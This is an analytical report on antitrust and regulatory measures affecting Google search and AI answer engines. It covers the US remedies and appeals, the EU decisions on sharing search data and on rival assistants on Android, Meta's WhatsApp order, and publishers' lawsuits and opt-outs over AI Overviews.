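Mehta added that allowing payments was "more palatable" than it would have been a year earlier. Investors had once avoided internet search, but hundreds of billions of dollars were now going to companies whose products threatened it. He hoped these companies could compete for defaults if their products were better, and offered to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

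This is the least convincing part of the ruling. An AI company with plenty of capital for training models may still be unable to match Google's bid, because Google earns much more from the searches that a default brings in. The court conceded that this would give distributors an incentive to stay with Google, and that the payments could weaken the other remedies.

### What Google must do

The judgment lasts six years. It bars Google from exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini to get the Play Store, or make payments for Search depend on the placement of Gemini. It also may not tie revenue-share payments to placements that last more than a year, or forbid a partner from carrying a rival's AI product.

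In a contract that began in January 2025, Google agreed to pay Samsung fixed sums, a fee for each activated device and a share of Gemini's revenue. In return, Samsung installs the Gemini app and sets it to open when the user holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Deals like this remain lawful if the partner is free to work with others. Perplexity's agreement with Motorola suggests that this freedom may be of limited value to a smaller company. Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new phones, but not on the home screen, and users cannot open it with a spoken command.

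The court also ordered Google to share data with companies that qualify as competitors. The table shows the terms in the September 2025 ruling.

| Type of data | What Google must share | What Google may keep | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Each page's address, duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and the type of device it suits | The content of the pages, and their popularity and quality scores | Once per company |
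| User interactions | Queries, the results shown, and users' clicks and other responses, from the data behind two ranking systems | The ranking systems themselves | At least twice, up to a limit |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things | Nothing | Everything | Never |
| Data for training Gemini models | Nothing | Everything | Never |

The index data shows where web pages are and which ones are probably worthless, but a competitor still has to visit the pages and build its own index. Google must supply this data at marginal cost. The court limited it to a single snapshot so that rivals would have to innovate rather than rely on Google's work. The court allowed more than one delivery of user data because it goes out of date faster.

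Both kinds of data could help an answer engine find current pages to base its answers on. OpenAI decided to build its own index after having trouble with the quality of outside search providers. It aimed to answer 80% of queries from that index, but the remaining 20% are much harder because they depend on obscure sources. Cue thought AI companies still lacked only a better index to compete with Google for Apple's default search placement.

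The court was less persuaded that Google's search data had given it better AI models. Google does not use clicks and queries in the first and largest stage of training Gemini, and the Gemini app was not distinctly more accurate than other chatbots. The government had therefore not shown that sharing Gemini's training data would help competition.

Companies that cannot wait to build their own index may benefit more from syndication. Google must offer qualified competitors its search results and text advertisements, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology. OpenAI had previously asked Google to supply search results for its answers. Google declined, although it had agreed to provide a similar service to Meta.

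The court also rejected proposals to require screens on which users choose a search engine, to ban Google from favouring its own services, and to give publishers more control over Google's use of their content. Penske, Chegg and local newspapers are now challenging that use in separate lawsuits.

### Which AI companies can get the data

The government's draft offered data and syndication to companies with a plan to compete "in" the markets for general search or text advertisements. That wording might have excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, whose products do much besides search. Mehta changed "in" to "in or with" and added providers of generative AI products to the definition of a competitor.

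The parties disagreed about what counts as a generative AI product. The government proposed a definition covering anything that used generative AI, including features in Gmail and Google Photos, while Google wanted a set of narrower terms. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment on 5 December, the court limited the definition to products whose main functions include answering questions on many subjects from publicly available information, which describes an AI answer engine almost exactly.

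A competitor must also meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show that it plans to invest and compete. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek might fail the national security condition, and a company that only wanted to resell Google's results might be rejected for having no real plan to compete.

Google asked for every company to prove its eligibility again each year, since some might take the data and then abandon their plans. The government called this unnecessary bureaucracy, but the District Court agreed with Google, partly because an audit might come only after somebody had misused the data. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to meet this requirement without difficulty.

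The American court's remedies cover standalone answer engines, while the European Commission has yet to decide whether ChatGPT is a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper has duties towards other businesses, whereas a qualified competitor under the US remedies gains rights against Google and has few duties beyond protecting the data it receives.

### Delays in sharing the data

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but rivals did not receive the data then. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not yet had to provide any. A five-member technical committee, which the court created to help carry out the judgment, had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for choosing companies.

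Privacy may be the hardest of these problems. A rare query can identify the person who typed it, for example by combining a street name with an illness. But rare queries are the ones rivals most need, and one witness said that data without them would not be very useful. If the safeguards remove most of these queries, qualifying companies may get a large dataset that adds little to what they already know. The court left the number of deliveries open partly because it could not judge how useful the data would be after the safeguards were applied.

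In October, the parties were still arguing about how to implement the remedies order. Google told the court that the Justice Department and the states were demanding unreasonable measures that went beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Some dispute was almost inevitable because the order left many details for later. Delay helps Google because the order's six-year term is already running.

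### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause in the remedies, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on 3 February. The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

Google has asked the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. In its opening brief, Google argues that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn the two companies the most advertising revenue (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). In October it added that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", which it says settles the whole case (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)).

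Cue's testimony gives this argument some support, since Apple still considered Google the best choice for its customers in 2025. But the contracts helped make Google the best. If a company wins a default on quality, and the default then supplies the data that keeps it ahead, a later choice in its favour is weak evidence of fair competition. Google would have to persuade the appeals court that its lead came mainly from better engineering, or that the contracts did not exclude anyone in practice.

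The government defends the finding of liability but wants the court to reopen the question of payments. In its July brief, summarised by MLex (2026), it argues that Mehta made a legal error by rejecting the ban without first determining whether complete relief required it. It warns that "a competitive window may close" if Google can keep using its monopoly profits to make these payments. The states address AI more directly, arguing that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

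Google was already paying Samsung under a contract to put Gemini on its phones before the court decided on remedies, so this concern is more than theoretical. Judge Mehta answered that a court must also weigh the harm to phone makers, browser developers and consumers. Earlier decisions allow a judge to stop short of the remedy that would create the most competition, so the government may find it hard to show that he made a legal error rather than a debatable judgment.

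If Google wins on liability, the entire judgment would lose its basis, including the limits on Gemini contracts and the right to data. If the government wins, Mehta would probably have to reconsider the payment ban, which would take more time.

The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The court had not scheduled one by 21 October, according to the cover of the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Even if the court hears the appeal in December, it is unlikely to decide before 2027.

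### What the remedy can do for public knowledge

If the remedies survive, their most likely benefit is a larger number of capable answer engines. *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, doubts that any company will now build a traditional search engine to rival Google. That may be right, but answer engines also need a good index, so the data Google would have to share could still be valuable to companies that don't plan to offer traditional search.

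Access to Google's list of web addresses could also help readers find small sources. Turley told the court that OpenAI may not know that some uncommon sources exist. A new search index might miss a newspaper that covers one rural county, for example, and Google's list would reveal it. The answer engine would still have to visit the site, get past any block on its crawler and choose to cite the paper.

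It is uncertain how much access to Google's data would improve rivals. The economic study behind the Bing model estimated that it would raise the share of Bing's desktop results that users click from 23.5% to 24.8%, and that Bing would gain only about one percentage point of market share. The court thought the effect might be larger on mobile and for smaller search engines. The study did not examine answer engines.

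The shared data also reflects Google's choices. Users could click only on results that Google had shown them, and a company that buys syndicated results gets pages that Google has already ranked. Google objected that rivals could use the data to train a model that mimics its rankings. Mehta considered this fear overstated because rivals would lack most of Google's other technology. If rivals did mimic the rankings, Google would lose intellectual property, and readers would get answers from several companies that drew on much the same pages.

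None of the conditions for receiving data concern which sources an answer engine uses or what it tells its users. The court had little room to order otherwise, because an antitrust remedy has to fit the violation, which in this case was the exclusion of rival search engines. Someone who asks about the Paramount merger may eventually have more answer engines to choose from on a new phone, but the judgment does not require any of them to mention critics' arguments against it.

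## EU orders to open search data, phones and messaging to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two specification decisions on how Google must carry out its existing duties under the DMA. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, and Android users should be able to use rival AI assistants more fully from July 2027. Neither decision finds a breach or imposes a fine. In June the Commission issued a separate order to Meta, under competition law, about AI assistants on WhatsApp. Google and the American authorities are still arguing about how to share its search data.

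### What a search record contains

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to share four kinds of data with other search engines. Suppose someone in Ireland types "Nenagh hospital emergency closure petition", skips three results and spends four minutes on the fourth, an article in a local newspaper. The query data includes the words typed, the language, the type of device and the region. The view data lists every result shown, the ranking data gives each result's position on the page, and the click data records what the person opened and how long they stayed on it.

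From this record, a competitor could learn that the article exists and probably answered the question. The hospital search is a long-tail query, the kind that small search engines rarely see. In its account of the decision, PPC Land reports that 80% to 90% of queries over 13 months were each entered by only one user. Many competitors therefore buy results from a larger company, but this has become more expensive. In August 2025 Microsoft withdrew its service for buying Bing's results, and the replacement costs 40% to 483% more.

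Google has offered a dataset since March 2024, but it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. This rule and a second threshold for results removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, almost certainly including the hospital query. Only one company bought a licence, and only for a small sample.

| | Google's earlier offer | The July 2026 decision |
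|---|---|---|
| Test for including a query | 30 users typed the identical text | More than 50 users typed each part of it |
| Distinct queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual searches, in daily batches |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Most precise location | Country | Region, typically 150,000 to 800,000 people |
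| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Chatbots that search the web | Excluded | Included |

### How the new method keeps rare queries

Google must first remove account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could identify the user. It then splits each query into parts, such as a full name, a street address or a single word, and keeps the query only if more than 50 signed-in users have typed each part. A bank account number would fail this test, but the words "Nenagh", "hospital" and "petition" would probably all pass, so the record could stay in the data even if nobody else had ever combined them.

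Google must then check that at least 1,000 users searched on the same day with the same language, location and type of device. If there are fewer, Google replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. Finally, Google may link up to three searches by one person who was refining a query, but it must separate all the others.

Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. In an example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

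The Commission's method also excludes some useful data. Google must set a length limit that 95% of distinct queries in each language fall below, and drop any queries above it. This could matter more to answer engines than to ordinary search engines, because people tend to ask chatbots longer questions. The dataset will cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it will include only the first query in each AI Mode conversation, so rivals will learn much less about how people follow up an answer than about how they search. The Commission left data from Gemini for later talks.

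### Whether the data could identify people

In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs that identified users by number instead of name. Linking one user's searches for a surname, a local landscaper and a particular housing development was enough to compromise that person's privacy.

In April 2026 Google told a Politico newsletter that, under the Commission's draft rules, its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours. Some of the queries concerned sensitive matters such as pregnancy. The Commission replied that Google's engineers had selected worst cases and worked without the security controls that recipients of the data must have. It also found that Google had not shown that an attacker could identify a chosen person or large numbers of users.

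Two outside experts then tested for the Commission whether an attacker could work out which queries came from the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, their success rate was as low as 10% for queries on similar topics and close to chance for unrelated ones. It was much higher for nearly identical queries, at about 50% in groups of 5,000. The experts' report gave this last figure as 20%, which the Commission called a clerical error. The results are fairly reassuring because linking two versions of the same question reveals little compared with linking a person's unrelated searches, which can build a profile, as in the AOL case. However, the tests cannot rule out better methods of attack.

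The Commission relies on contracts to reduce the remaining risk. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, recipients must keep the data in a sealed-off system and may not combine it with other data or try to identify users. They must pass an independent audit before getting access, another within six months and one every year after that. PPC Land reports that they must also delete the data after 13 months.

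Google argues that the DMA requires it to anonymise the data before it leaves the company, so a contract cannot make up for weak anonymisation. It also doubts that anyone could reliably detect a recipient who secretly identified users. That is a fair point about audits, but Google's own method protected privacy largely by removing the data its competitors needed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called the April draft "an important first step" but recommended improvements to its anonymisation rules.

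### Which chatbots qualify and what they pay

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants and so have no right to Google's search data. The Commission disagreed because the part of a chatbot that searches the web works like any other search engine. This interpretation also strengthens the case for designating ChatGPT under the DMA's search category. If OpenAI requested the data as a search engine provider, it would be harder for the company to argue that ChatGPT is not a search engine.

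To qualify for Google's search data, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU and must have offered the service there for two years. A company less than two years old can instead meet the second condition by having raised more than €50 million. Google may reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk.

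Recipients may use the data to improve how their chatbots find and rank web pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

Google used to charge by the number of queries, and a full quarter's data cost between about €1.6 million and €9.9 million. From now on the price must reflect the extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return on the capital Google uses for it. Each recipient pays its own costs and an equal share of the common ones:

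one-off fee = own set-up costs + (common set-up costs ÷ expected number of recipients)

yearly fee = own running costs + (common running costs ÷ number of recipients that year)

Suppose the common costs are €12 million for set-up and €3 million a year, and six companies take part as expected. Each pays €2 million once and €500,000 a year, plus its own costs and the return. If only two remain after the first year, each company's yearly share rises to €1.5 million, so small companies benefit when others join.

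Google is allowed to add a margin when it charges recipients as large as a gatekeeper, but not when it charges small and medium-sized companies. OpenAI is probably large enough for the margin to apply, because its valuation is far above the DMA's threshold.

### Rival assistants on Android phones

The other specification decision concerns Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires Google to give competitors free access to the Android features its own services use. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. They can already install ChatGPT, but Google reserves many of the most convenient functions for Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open, including on phones from other manufacturers.

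Suppose someone reading an article about the Paramount merger wants to know what the deal means for CNN. Under the decision, the reader could open a rival assistant by voice or by holding down the home button, and the assistant could use the article on the screen to interpret the question. It could then send the answer to a friend through a messaging app. With the reader's consent, it could also offer information unprompted, such as a flight number when the flight is near.

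Google must make these changes in the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Google objects that the decision will weaken security. An assistant that reads private messages and operates other apps could cause serious harm if an attacker took control of it. The Commission therefore allows Google to restrict five of the features, including actions inside apps, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google must accept applications from 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

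Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google defines the detailed criteria, approves any outside certifiers and may temporarily suspend a rival it considers harmful. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper may not choose which companies get access. AI assistants may justify a stricter approach because they can do more damage than the connected devices in the Apple case. But the restricted features are among those that rivals most need to compete with Gemini.

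The restrictions matter less for services that only answer questions. The five restricted features do not include voice activation, the home button or live access to the screen, so an answer engine may not need certification to receive a spoken question and access what the user is reading.

### Google's court challenge

Google appealed against both decisions in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as warning of "irreversible harm to user privacy". Google also says Android is already open to other companies' services.

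Google also asked the General Court to suspend the search-data decision while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it refuses, Google will have to start sharing the data in January, and winning the case later would not undo those disclosures. If it agrees, rivals could wait years for the data.

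### Meta's exclusion of chatbots from WhatsApp

In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar other AI companies from offering their assistants there. The change would have left users with only Meta AI, its own chatbot. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month, as B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026) reports.

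Meta then offered its rivals access for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, its first interim order of this kind since 2019 (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). It is not a final finding that Meta broke the law.

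Meta said it would appeal and complained that European businesses paying for WhatsApp's service would subsidise OpenAI and other very large companies. The complaint has some force because the order does not distinguish between large and small competitors. However, MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes the order as restoring Meta's own earlier terms, which included free service messages. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

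The WhatsApp order and the specification decisions each took about six months. Meta had to act within days, whereas Google has about a year to change Android. Meta could comply quickly because it had offered the same access before, but most of the Android functions have never been available to rivals.

### Why access may not be enough

The DMA already requires Google to show choice screens, on which people select a browser or search engine instead of accepting a preset one. The effect on search seems to have been small. PPC Land cites a July 2026 University of Antwerp analysis that found DMA remedies had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90% of the search market. Six million people are little more than 1% of the EU's population, and many of them may still search with Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. The figures do not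 show how many people would have left Google without the screens.

Habit may be less of an obstacle for ChatGPT, which already attracts well over 100 million Europeans a month, than for a small, little-known European assistant. Phone makers may also continue to preinstall assistants and sell the default position, so a lesser-known company would still have to persuade people to look for its app, even if the app worked as well as Gemini once installed.

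Computing power is another barrier. Search data can help a company find better pages, but it does not reduce the cost of training a large model or running it for millions of people. Under the Android decision, rivals get equal access to the small Google models that run on the phone, which can summarise or proofread text. Using these models could save rivals some money, but harder questions will still need a data centre. Complying with the audits and security rules for search data also costs money. OpenAI and Microsoft can probably afford this more easily than a start-up, so they may benefit most at first.

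As under the American order, recipients do not get the text of web pages, so a competitor would still have to collect the article about the Nenagh hospital from the newspaper's site. Many large websites allow only a few companies' crawlers, but nearly all allow Google's because they need to appear in its results. A rival could therefore know which article answered the question but be unable to use it without the publisher's permission.

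## Publishers' claims over the use of their work in AI answers

Google's rivals often need a publisher's permission to use an article in an AI answer, and some pay for it. Google has obtained the same kind of material for free, because publishers must allow its crawler to access their sites if they want to appear in its search results. A federal judge in Washington has dismissed three lawsuits over this arrangement. The European Commission is still investigating it, and the UK has ordered Google to change it.

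### How control of search could supply free articles

The most detailed version of the complaint is in Penske Media Corporation's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), a February court brief. Penske owns more than 25 publications, including Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, with over 120 million visitors a month in the US.

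For years, publishers let Google copy their pages for its index in return for visitors from its search results, an arrangement Google called a "fundamental fair exchange". Penske argues that Google then added three uses to the exchange: training AI models on the articles, supplying the models with current articles to base answers on (known as grounding), and showing readers the resulting summaries. The chief executive of another publisher, People Inc., complained that Google uses a single crawler to collect pages for both search and AI, so publishers can't block one use without blocking the other.

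Almost all of Penske's search visitors come from Google, so the company did not consider leaving Google a realistic option. AI developers without a dominant search engine have no comparable traffic to withhold, and Penske says they have paid tens of millions of dollars to license the uses that Google gets for free. Penske therefore claims that it loses both licence fees and the readers who stop at Google's summaries. It also argues that getting the material for free gives Google an unfair advantage over AI companies that pay.

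The comparison with those companies is fair for AI answers but less so for search itself. Bing and DuckDuckGo do not normally pay to list a page either, so more competition in search might not have led search engines to pay for indexing. The licence fees are also an imperfect guide to what Google would have paid, because a developer that signs a licence may be buying protection from a copyright lawsuit as well as the articles.

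### What each legal claim must prove

Publishers have tried several American claims, and European law offers a different one.

| Claim | What the publisher or authority must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive reciprocal dealing (US) | An exchange in which one side uses market power to get better terms than a free market would give it | Whether Google and publishers have an agreement at all |
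| Tying (US) | Two separate products, and a buyer forced to take the second to get the first | Publishers supply articles and do not buy a second product |
| Monopoly maintenance (US) | Monopoly power, acquired or kept by excluding rivals | Publishers lose money in publishing, while the rivals lose it in search |
| Unfair trading terms (EU) | A dominant company that imposes unfair prices or conditions | Deciding which terms are unfair |

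Reciprocal dealing is the least familiar of these. In the leading Supreme Court case, from 1965, the food distributor Consolidated Foods had bought a maker of dried onion and garlic. Food processors that sold to Consolidated then had a reason to buy their seasoning from its new subsidiary, whether or not it was the best on offer. Penske applied the same idea to a company that sends search visitors to publishers and wants their articles. John Mark Newman, an antitrust scholar, noted in the Columbia Journalism Review that Penske was partly drawing on history. Penske quoted a test from a 1990 appeals court opinion, which the same court later set aside for other reasons.

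Private plaintiffs in the US must also show antitrust injury, which is a loss of the kind the law is meant to prevent, suffered in the market where competition has been reduced. If a supermarket illegally drives its competitors out of business, a farmer who sold vegetables to them loses money, but courts usually regard that loss as too indirect and leave the case to the competitors and the shoppers. The farmer would have a claim if the supermarkets had agreed among themselves to hold down the price they paid for vegetables.

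### The Helena ruling

Helena World Chronicle runs two local news sites in Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers runs 22 in Mississippi. They sued Google in December 2023 on behalf of every American publisher of online text news that it had indexed since November 2019. They alleged that Google accounted for 95% of publishers' search traffic. Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, who had also decided the government's search case, dismissed the suit on 20 March 2026. At this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim.

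Most of the claims about search failed for lack of antitrust injury. The publishers first argued that they were suppliers of content to Google. Judge Mehta rejected this because they had lost profits and licence fees as publishers of news, while the reduced competition was among search engines. They also argued that they were customers who bought search traffic with their articles. He found this contradictory, since traffic could not be both Google's payment for the articles and the product the publishers bought. Nor had they described any agreement to buy anything. On the facts they alleged, news sites make their pages available "in the hope that Google users will navigate there by clicking links".

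The publishers also accused Google of monopolising online news, but this claim failed because Mehta rejected their estimate of its market share. They had calculated a 66% share by comparing all visits to Google and YouTube, 767.8 billion in a year, with visits to other large sites. Mehta called the inference "utterly fanciful". The method counted music videos and shopping searches as news, and would have counted a Reddit discussion of the best cookies in Washington, but seemed to leave out the apps of CNN and The New York Times. The publishers had also conceded that it was fairly easy to start an online news site.

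A better estimate would count only the visits people make to find news. Google probably has the best data on this, but plaintiffs normally get a company's records only after their case survives a motion to dismiss. That makes a claim about power over news especially hard to start, even though plurality law deals with that kind of power.

The publishers' tying claim required two separate products. Mehta held that AI Overviews are a feature of Google Search, because he could hardly imagine people wanting one type of Google result separately from the search engine. Otherwise, he reasoned, every type of result might count as a product. He thought that Gemini "may very well be a separate product", but the publishers did not buy anything from Gemini, so basing the claim on it instead would not have saved the claim. They described a single exchange of articles for traffic, and courts have tended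 to treat pressure in such exchanges as hard bargaining.

PPC Land regards the passage on Gemini as an opening for future lawsuits. The opening may be narrow, because publishers can already withhold content from Gemini through the Google-Extended setting without leaving Google Search. Until this summer, they had no such option for the Google product that counted as part of search, which a court was less likely than Gemini to treat as separate.

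Mehta also doubted that the arrangement harmed Google's competitors, since Bing and DuckDuckGo could collect the same articles for their own AI products. That is true if the publisher leaves its site open to them, but less convincing if it blocks AI crawlers other than Google's and charges for access, as Penske later argued.

The court also dismissed the remaining claims, including a challenge to Google's purchases of Android, YouTube and DeepMind that came 10 to 20 years too late. According to the complaint, Helena World Chronicle, a small newspaper, obtained police body-camera footage through a public records request and published it. People who found the video through Google Search allegedly went to a YouTube channel that had copied it, so the newspaper lost those visits.

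### The Chegg and Penske ruling

Chegg, an education technology company, and Penske filed separate lawsuits in 2025, and both came before Mehta. Penske had more support for its case than the Arkansas publisher did. It could cite Mehta's own finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and it pointed to a growing trade in licences for AI. It also argued that Google was the only important buyer of content for search and had used that power to set the price at zero. On this argument, publishers were harmed as sellers in the same market where Google used its power.

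Google replied that it had never promised to deliver traffic, that it sent visitors to websites for free, and that AI Overviews improved its product. At the hearing, Mehta seemed to sympathise with the publishers. Search Engine Journal, a trade site, relied on posts by Jason Kint, who attended the hearing and runs a trade association for publishers. According to Kint, Mehta said that the situation "all seems really unfair" and that Google had built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers". Mehta also said that a market was forming for the material AI companies need, and that product improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". The article in Search Engine Journal suggested that the case might survive.

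Mehta dismissed both lawsuits on 30 September, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The central problem was the lack of an agreement. The publishers expected Google to send them visitors if they made their content available for free, but "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Mehta acknowledged the financial pressure on publishers but did not think antitrust law could replace legislation on the economic effects of new technology (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search*).

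The reasoning is persuasive about traffic, because a newspaper whose visits from Google halve after a ranking change has no contract to enforce. It is less persuasive about the condition Google attached to its search engine. Publishers knew they could appear in the results only if they also accepted AI summaries, and they stayed. One could call that an offer they accepted under pressure, which is roughly what Penske meant by coercion.

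Mehta had already considered publishers' problems in the government's case, where he rejected a proposal to give them more control. According to Digiday, he accepted that they have "little choice" but to let Google crawl their sites. But no publisher had testified, and he said "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". The publishers' own cases did not get far enough for them to present evidence.

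Appeals from these rulings go to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which is also considering the government's case. Publishers will lose the best-established part of their argument if that court overturns the finding that Google broke the law. Even if the court upholds the finding, they will still need to show an agreement or an injury that American law recognises.

Legislation is not an easy alternative either. The Helena complaint alleged that Google had blocked access to news in Spain, Australia, Canada and California when lawmakers there tried to make it negotiate payments. A publisher that depends on Google for visitors could lose more from a block than it would gain in fees.

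### The British order on publisher controls

The Arkansas and Mississippi publishers asked the American court to let them opt out of AI Overviews without being demoted in ordinary search results. Judge Mehta found no legal basis for that request. Less than three months later, the CMA imposed much the same rule on Google in the UK.

Under the order of 3 June 2026, a publisher can choose among three levels of access:

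- It can allow Google to list its pages and use them in AI answers.
- It can withhold them from AI Overviews and AI Mode while keeping its ordinary search listing.
- It can block Google's search crawler and disappear from both.

*Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new opt-out does not affect a site's ordinary search ranking. The American plaintiffs mainly lacked this separation of search from AI answers. Google-Extended remains a separate choice for Gemini.

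In the UK, the CMA's designation of Google in general search already covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the regulator could act without finding an unlawful agreement or identifying an injured publisher. In Washington, Judge Mehta also treated AI Overviews as part of search, but that conclusion led him to reject the tying claim.

Google announced its opt-out on the day of the British order and has since extended it worldwide, so Helena World Chronicle can use an opt-out that it failed to win in court. But Google is required to offer it only in Britain, so publishers elsewhere will have it only as long as Google chooses to keep offering it.

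Even if a newspaper's ranking is protected and it is the first ordinary result, it can still appear below a long AI answer based on its competitors' reporting. Suppose a newspaper would get 100 visits from a set of searches if Google showed no AI overview. With an overview, it gets 62 visits, 5 of them through citations in the overview. This 38% fall is in line with the one Agarwal and Sen measured. If the newspaper opts out alone, Google can write the overview from other sources, so the newspaper loses the 5 visits and keeps 57. If every newspaper opts out and the overview disappears, it gets 100.

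A single publisher therefore has little reason to leave, even if publishers as a group would gain. They could leave together, but competitors who coordinate a boycott may break competition law themselves. Publishers with exclusive material are in a better position, since Google may have no other source for an answer, but they can lose that advantage if somebody copies the material. Helena World Chronicle's opt-out, for example, would cover its own website but not the copy of its footage on YouTube.

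The order gives publishers a right to refuse but does not set a price. A publisher can ask for payment in return for permission, though its bargaining position depends on how much Google would lose without its articles.

### The European investigation

The European Commission began investigating Google in December 2025. According to PPC Land, the investigation concerns Google's use of publishers' content for AI without compensating them appropriately or giving them a workable way to refuse. It could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. After almost a year, the Commission has not reached a decision.

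In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. Stanciuc reports that it asked whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It also asked what they thought of Google's decision in May to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. The deadline fell three days before the opt-out became available to all websites, so many publishers had to answer without having tried it.

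Low use of the opt-out would be ambiguous evidence. Publishers may stay because they value the citations, or because they would lose visits and gain nothing if they left while others stayed. The question about what would persuade them to leave is more useful, since the answers could distinguish between these reasons.

In October, five French trade associations added a complaint. They represent magazines, specialist titles, independent news sites, online services and digital marketing businesses. In a joint statement reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), they describe publishers as dependent on Google's search engine while Google uses their content for features likely to replace visits to their sites, "without any transparency or effective control being given to them". They say they have gathered documentary evidence from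 French publishers, but they have not published the complaint. Their statement gives no traffic figures and does not name the treaty article they think Google breached.

The French evidence could be valuable because Google introduced AI Overviews and AI Mode in France only on 22 July 2026. Publishers can compare their traffic before and after this recent launch, although summer holidays and other changes may distort the comparison. The late launch also weakens part of the complaint, because French publishers spent at most 40 days without an opt-out before Google made it available to all websites. Most of their case will depend on whether the opt-out gives them a real choice.

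French publishers won on a similar point in March 2024, when France's competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments it had made about paying for news. Among other things, Google had used publishers' content for Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, without letting them opt out of that use and still appear as before in its other services. The case rested on those commitments, so the authority did not have to decide whether the practice would be an abuse without them.

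### Why European law is more receptive

American antitrust law generally allows a monopolist to use the power it already has. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court treated charging high monopoly prices as lawful in itself, and even as a useful reward for investment and innovation. Much the same reasoning applies to a dominant buyer that pays too little. To win, a plaintiff usually has to show that the buyer also excluded competitors or made an unlawful agreement, and that the plaintiff suffered the kind of injury antitrust law is meant to prevent.

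Article 102 lists imposing unfair prices or other unfair trading conditions as an example of abuse. A single company can commit this abuse, so the Commission does not need to prove an agreement between Google and the publishers. It may also treat the publishers as the direct victims. Similarly, a farmer has a claim against a dominant supermarket that pays unfairly little, even if no other supermarket is involved.

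A 1974 European case resembles the publishers' complaint. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, required its members to transfer all their present and future copyrights. The Court of Justice held that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations that it did not need for its purpose and that unfairly restricted its members' freedom over their own work. Publishers could argue by analogy that Google has to copy an article to list it in search results, but does not have to write its own answer from it.

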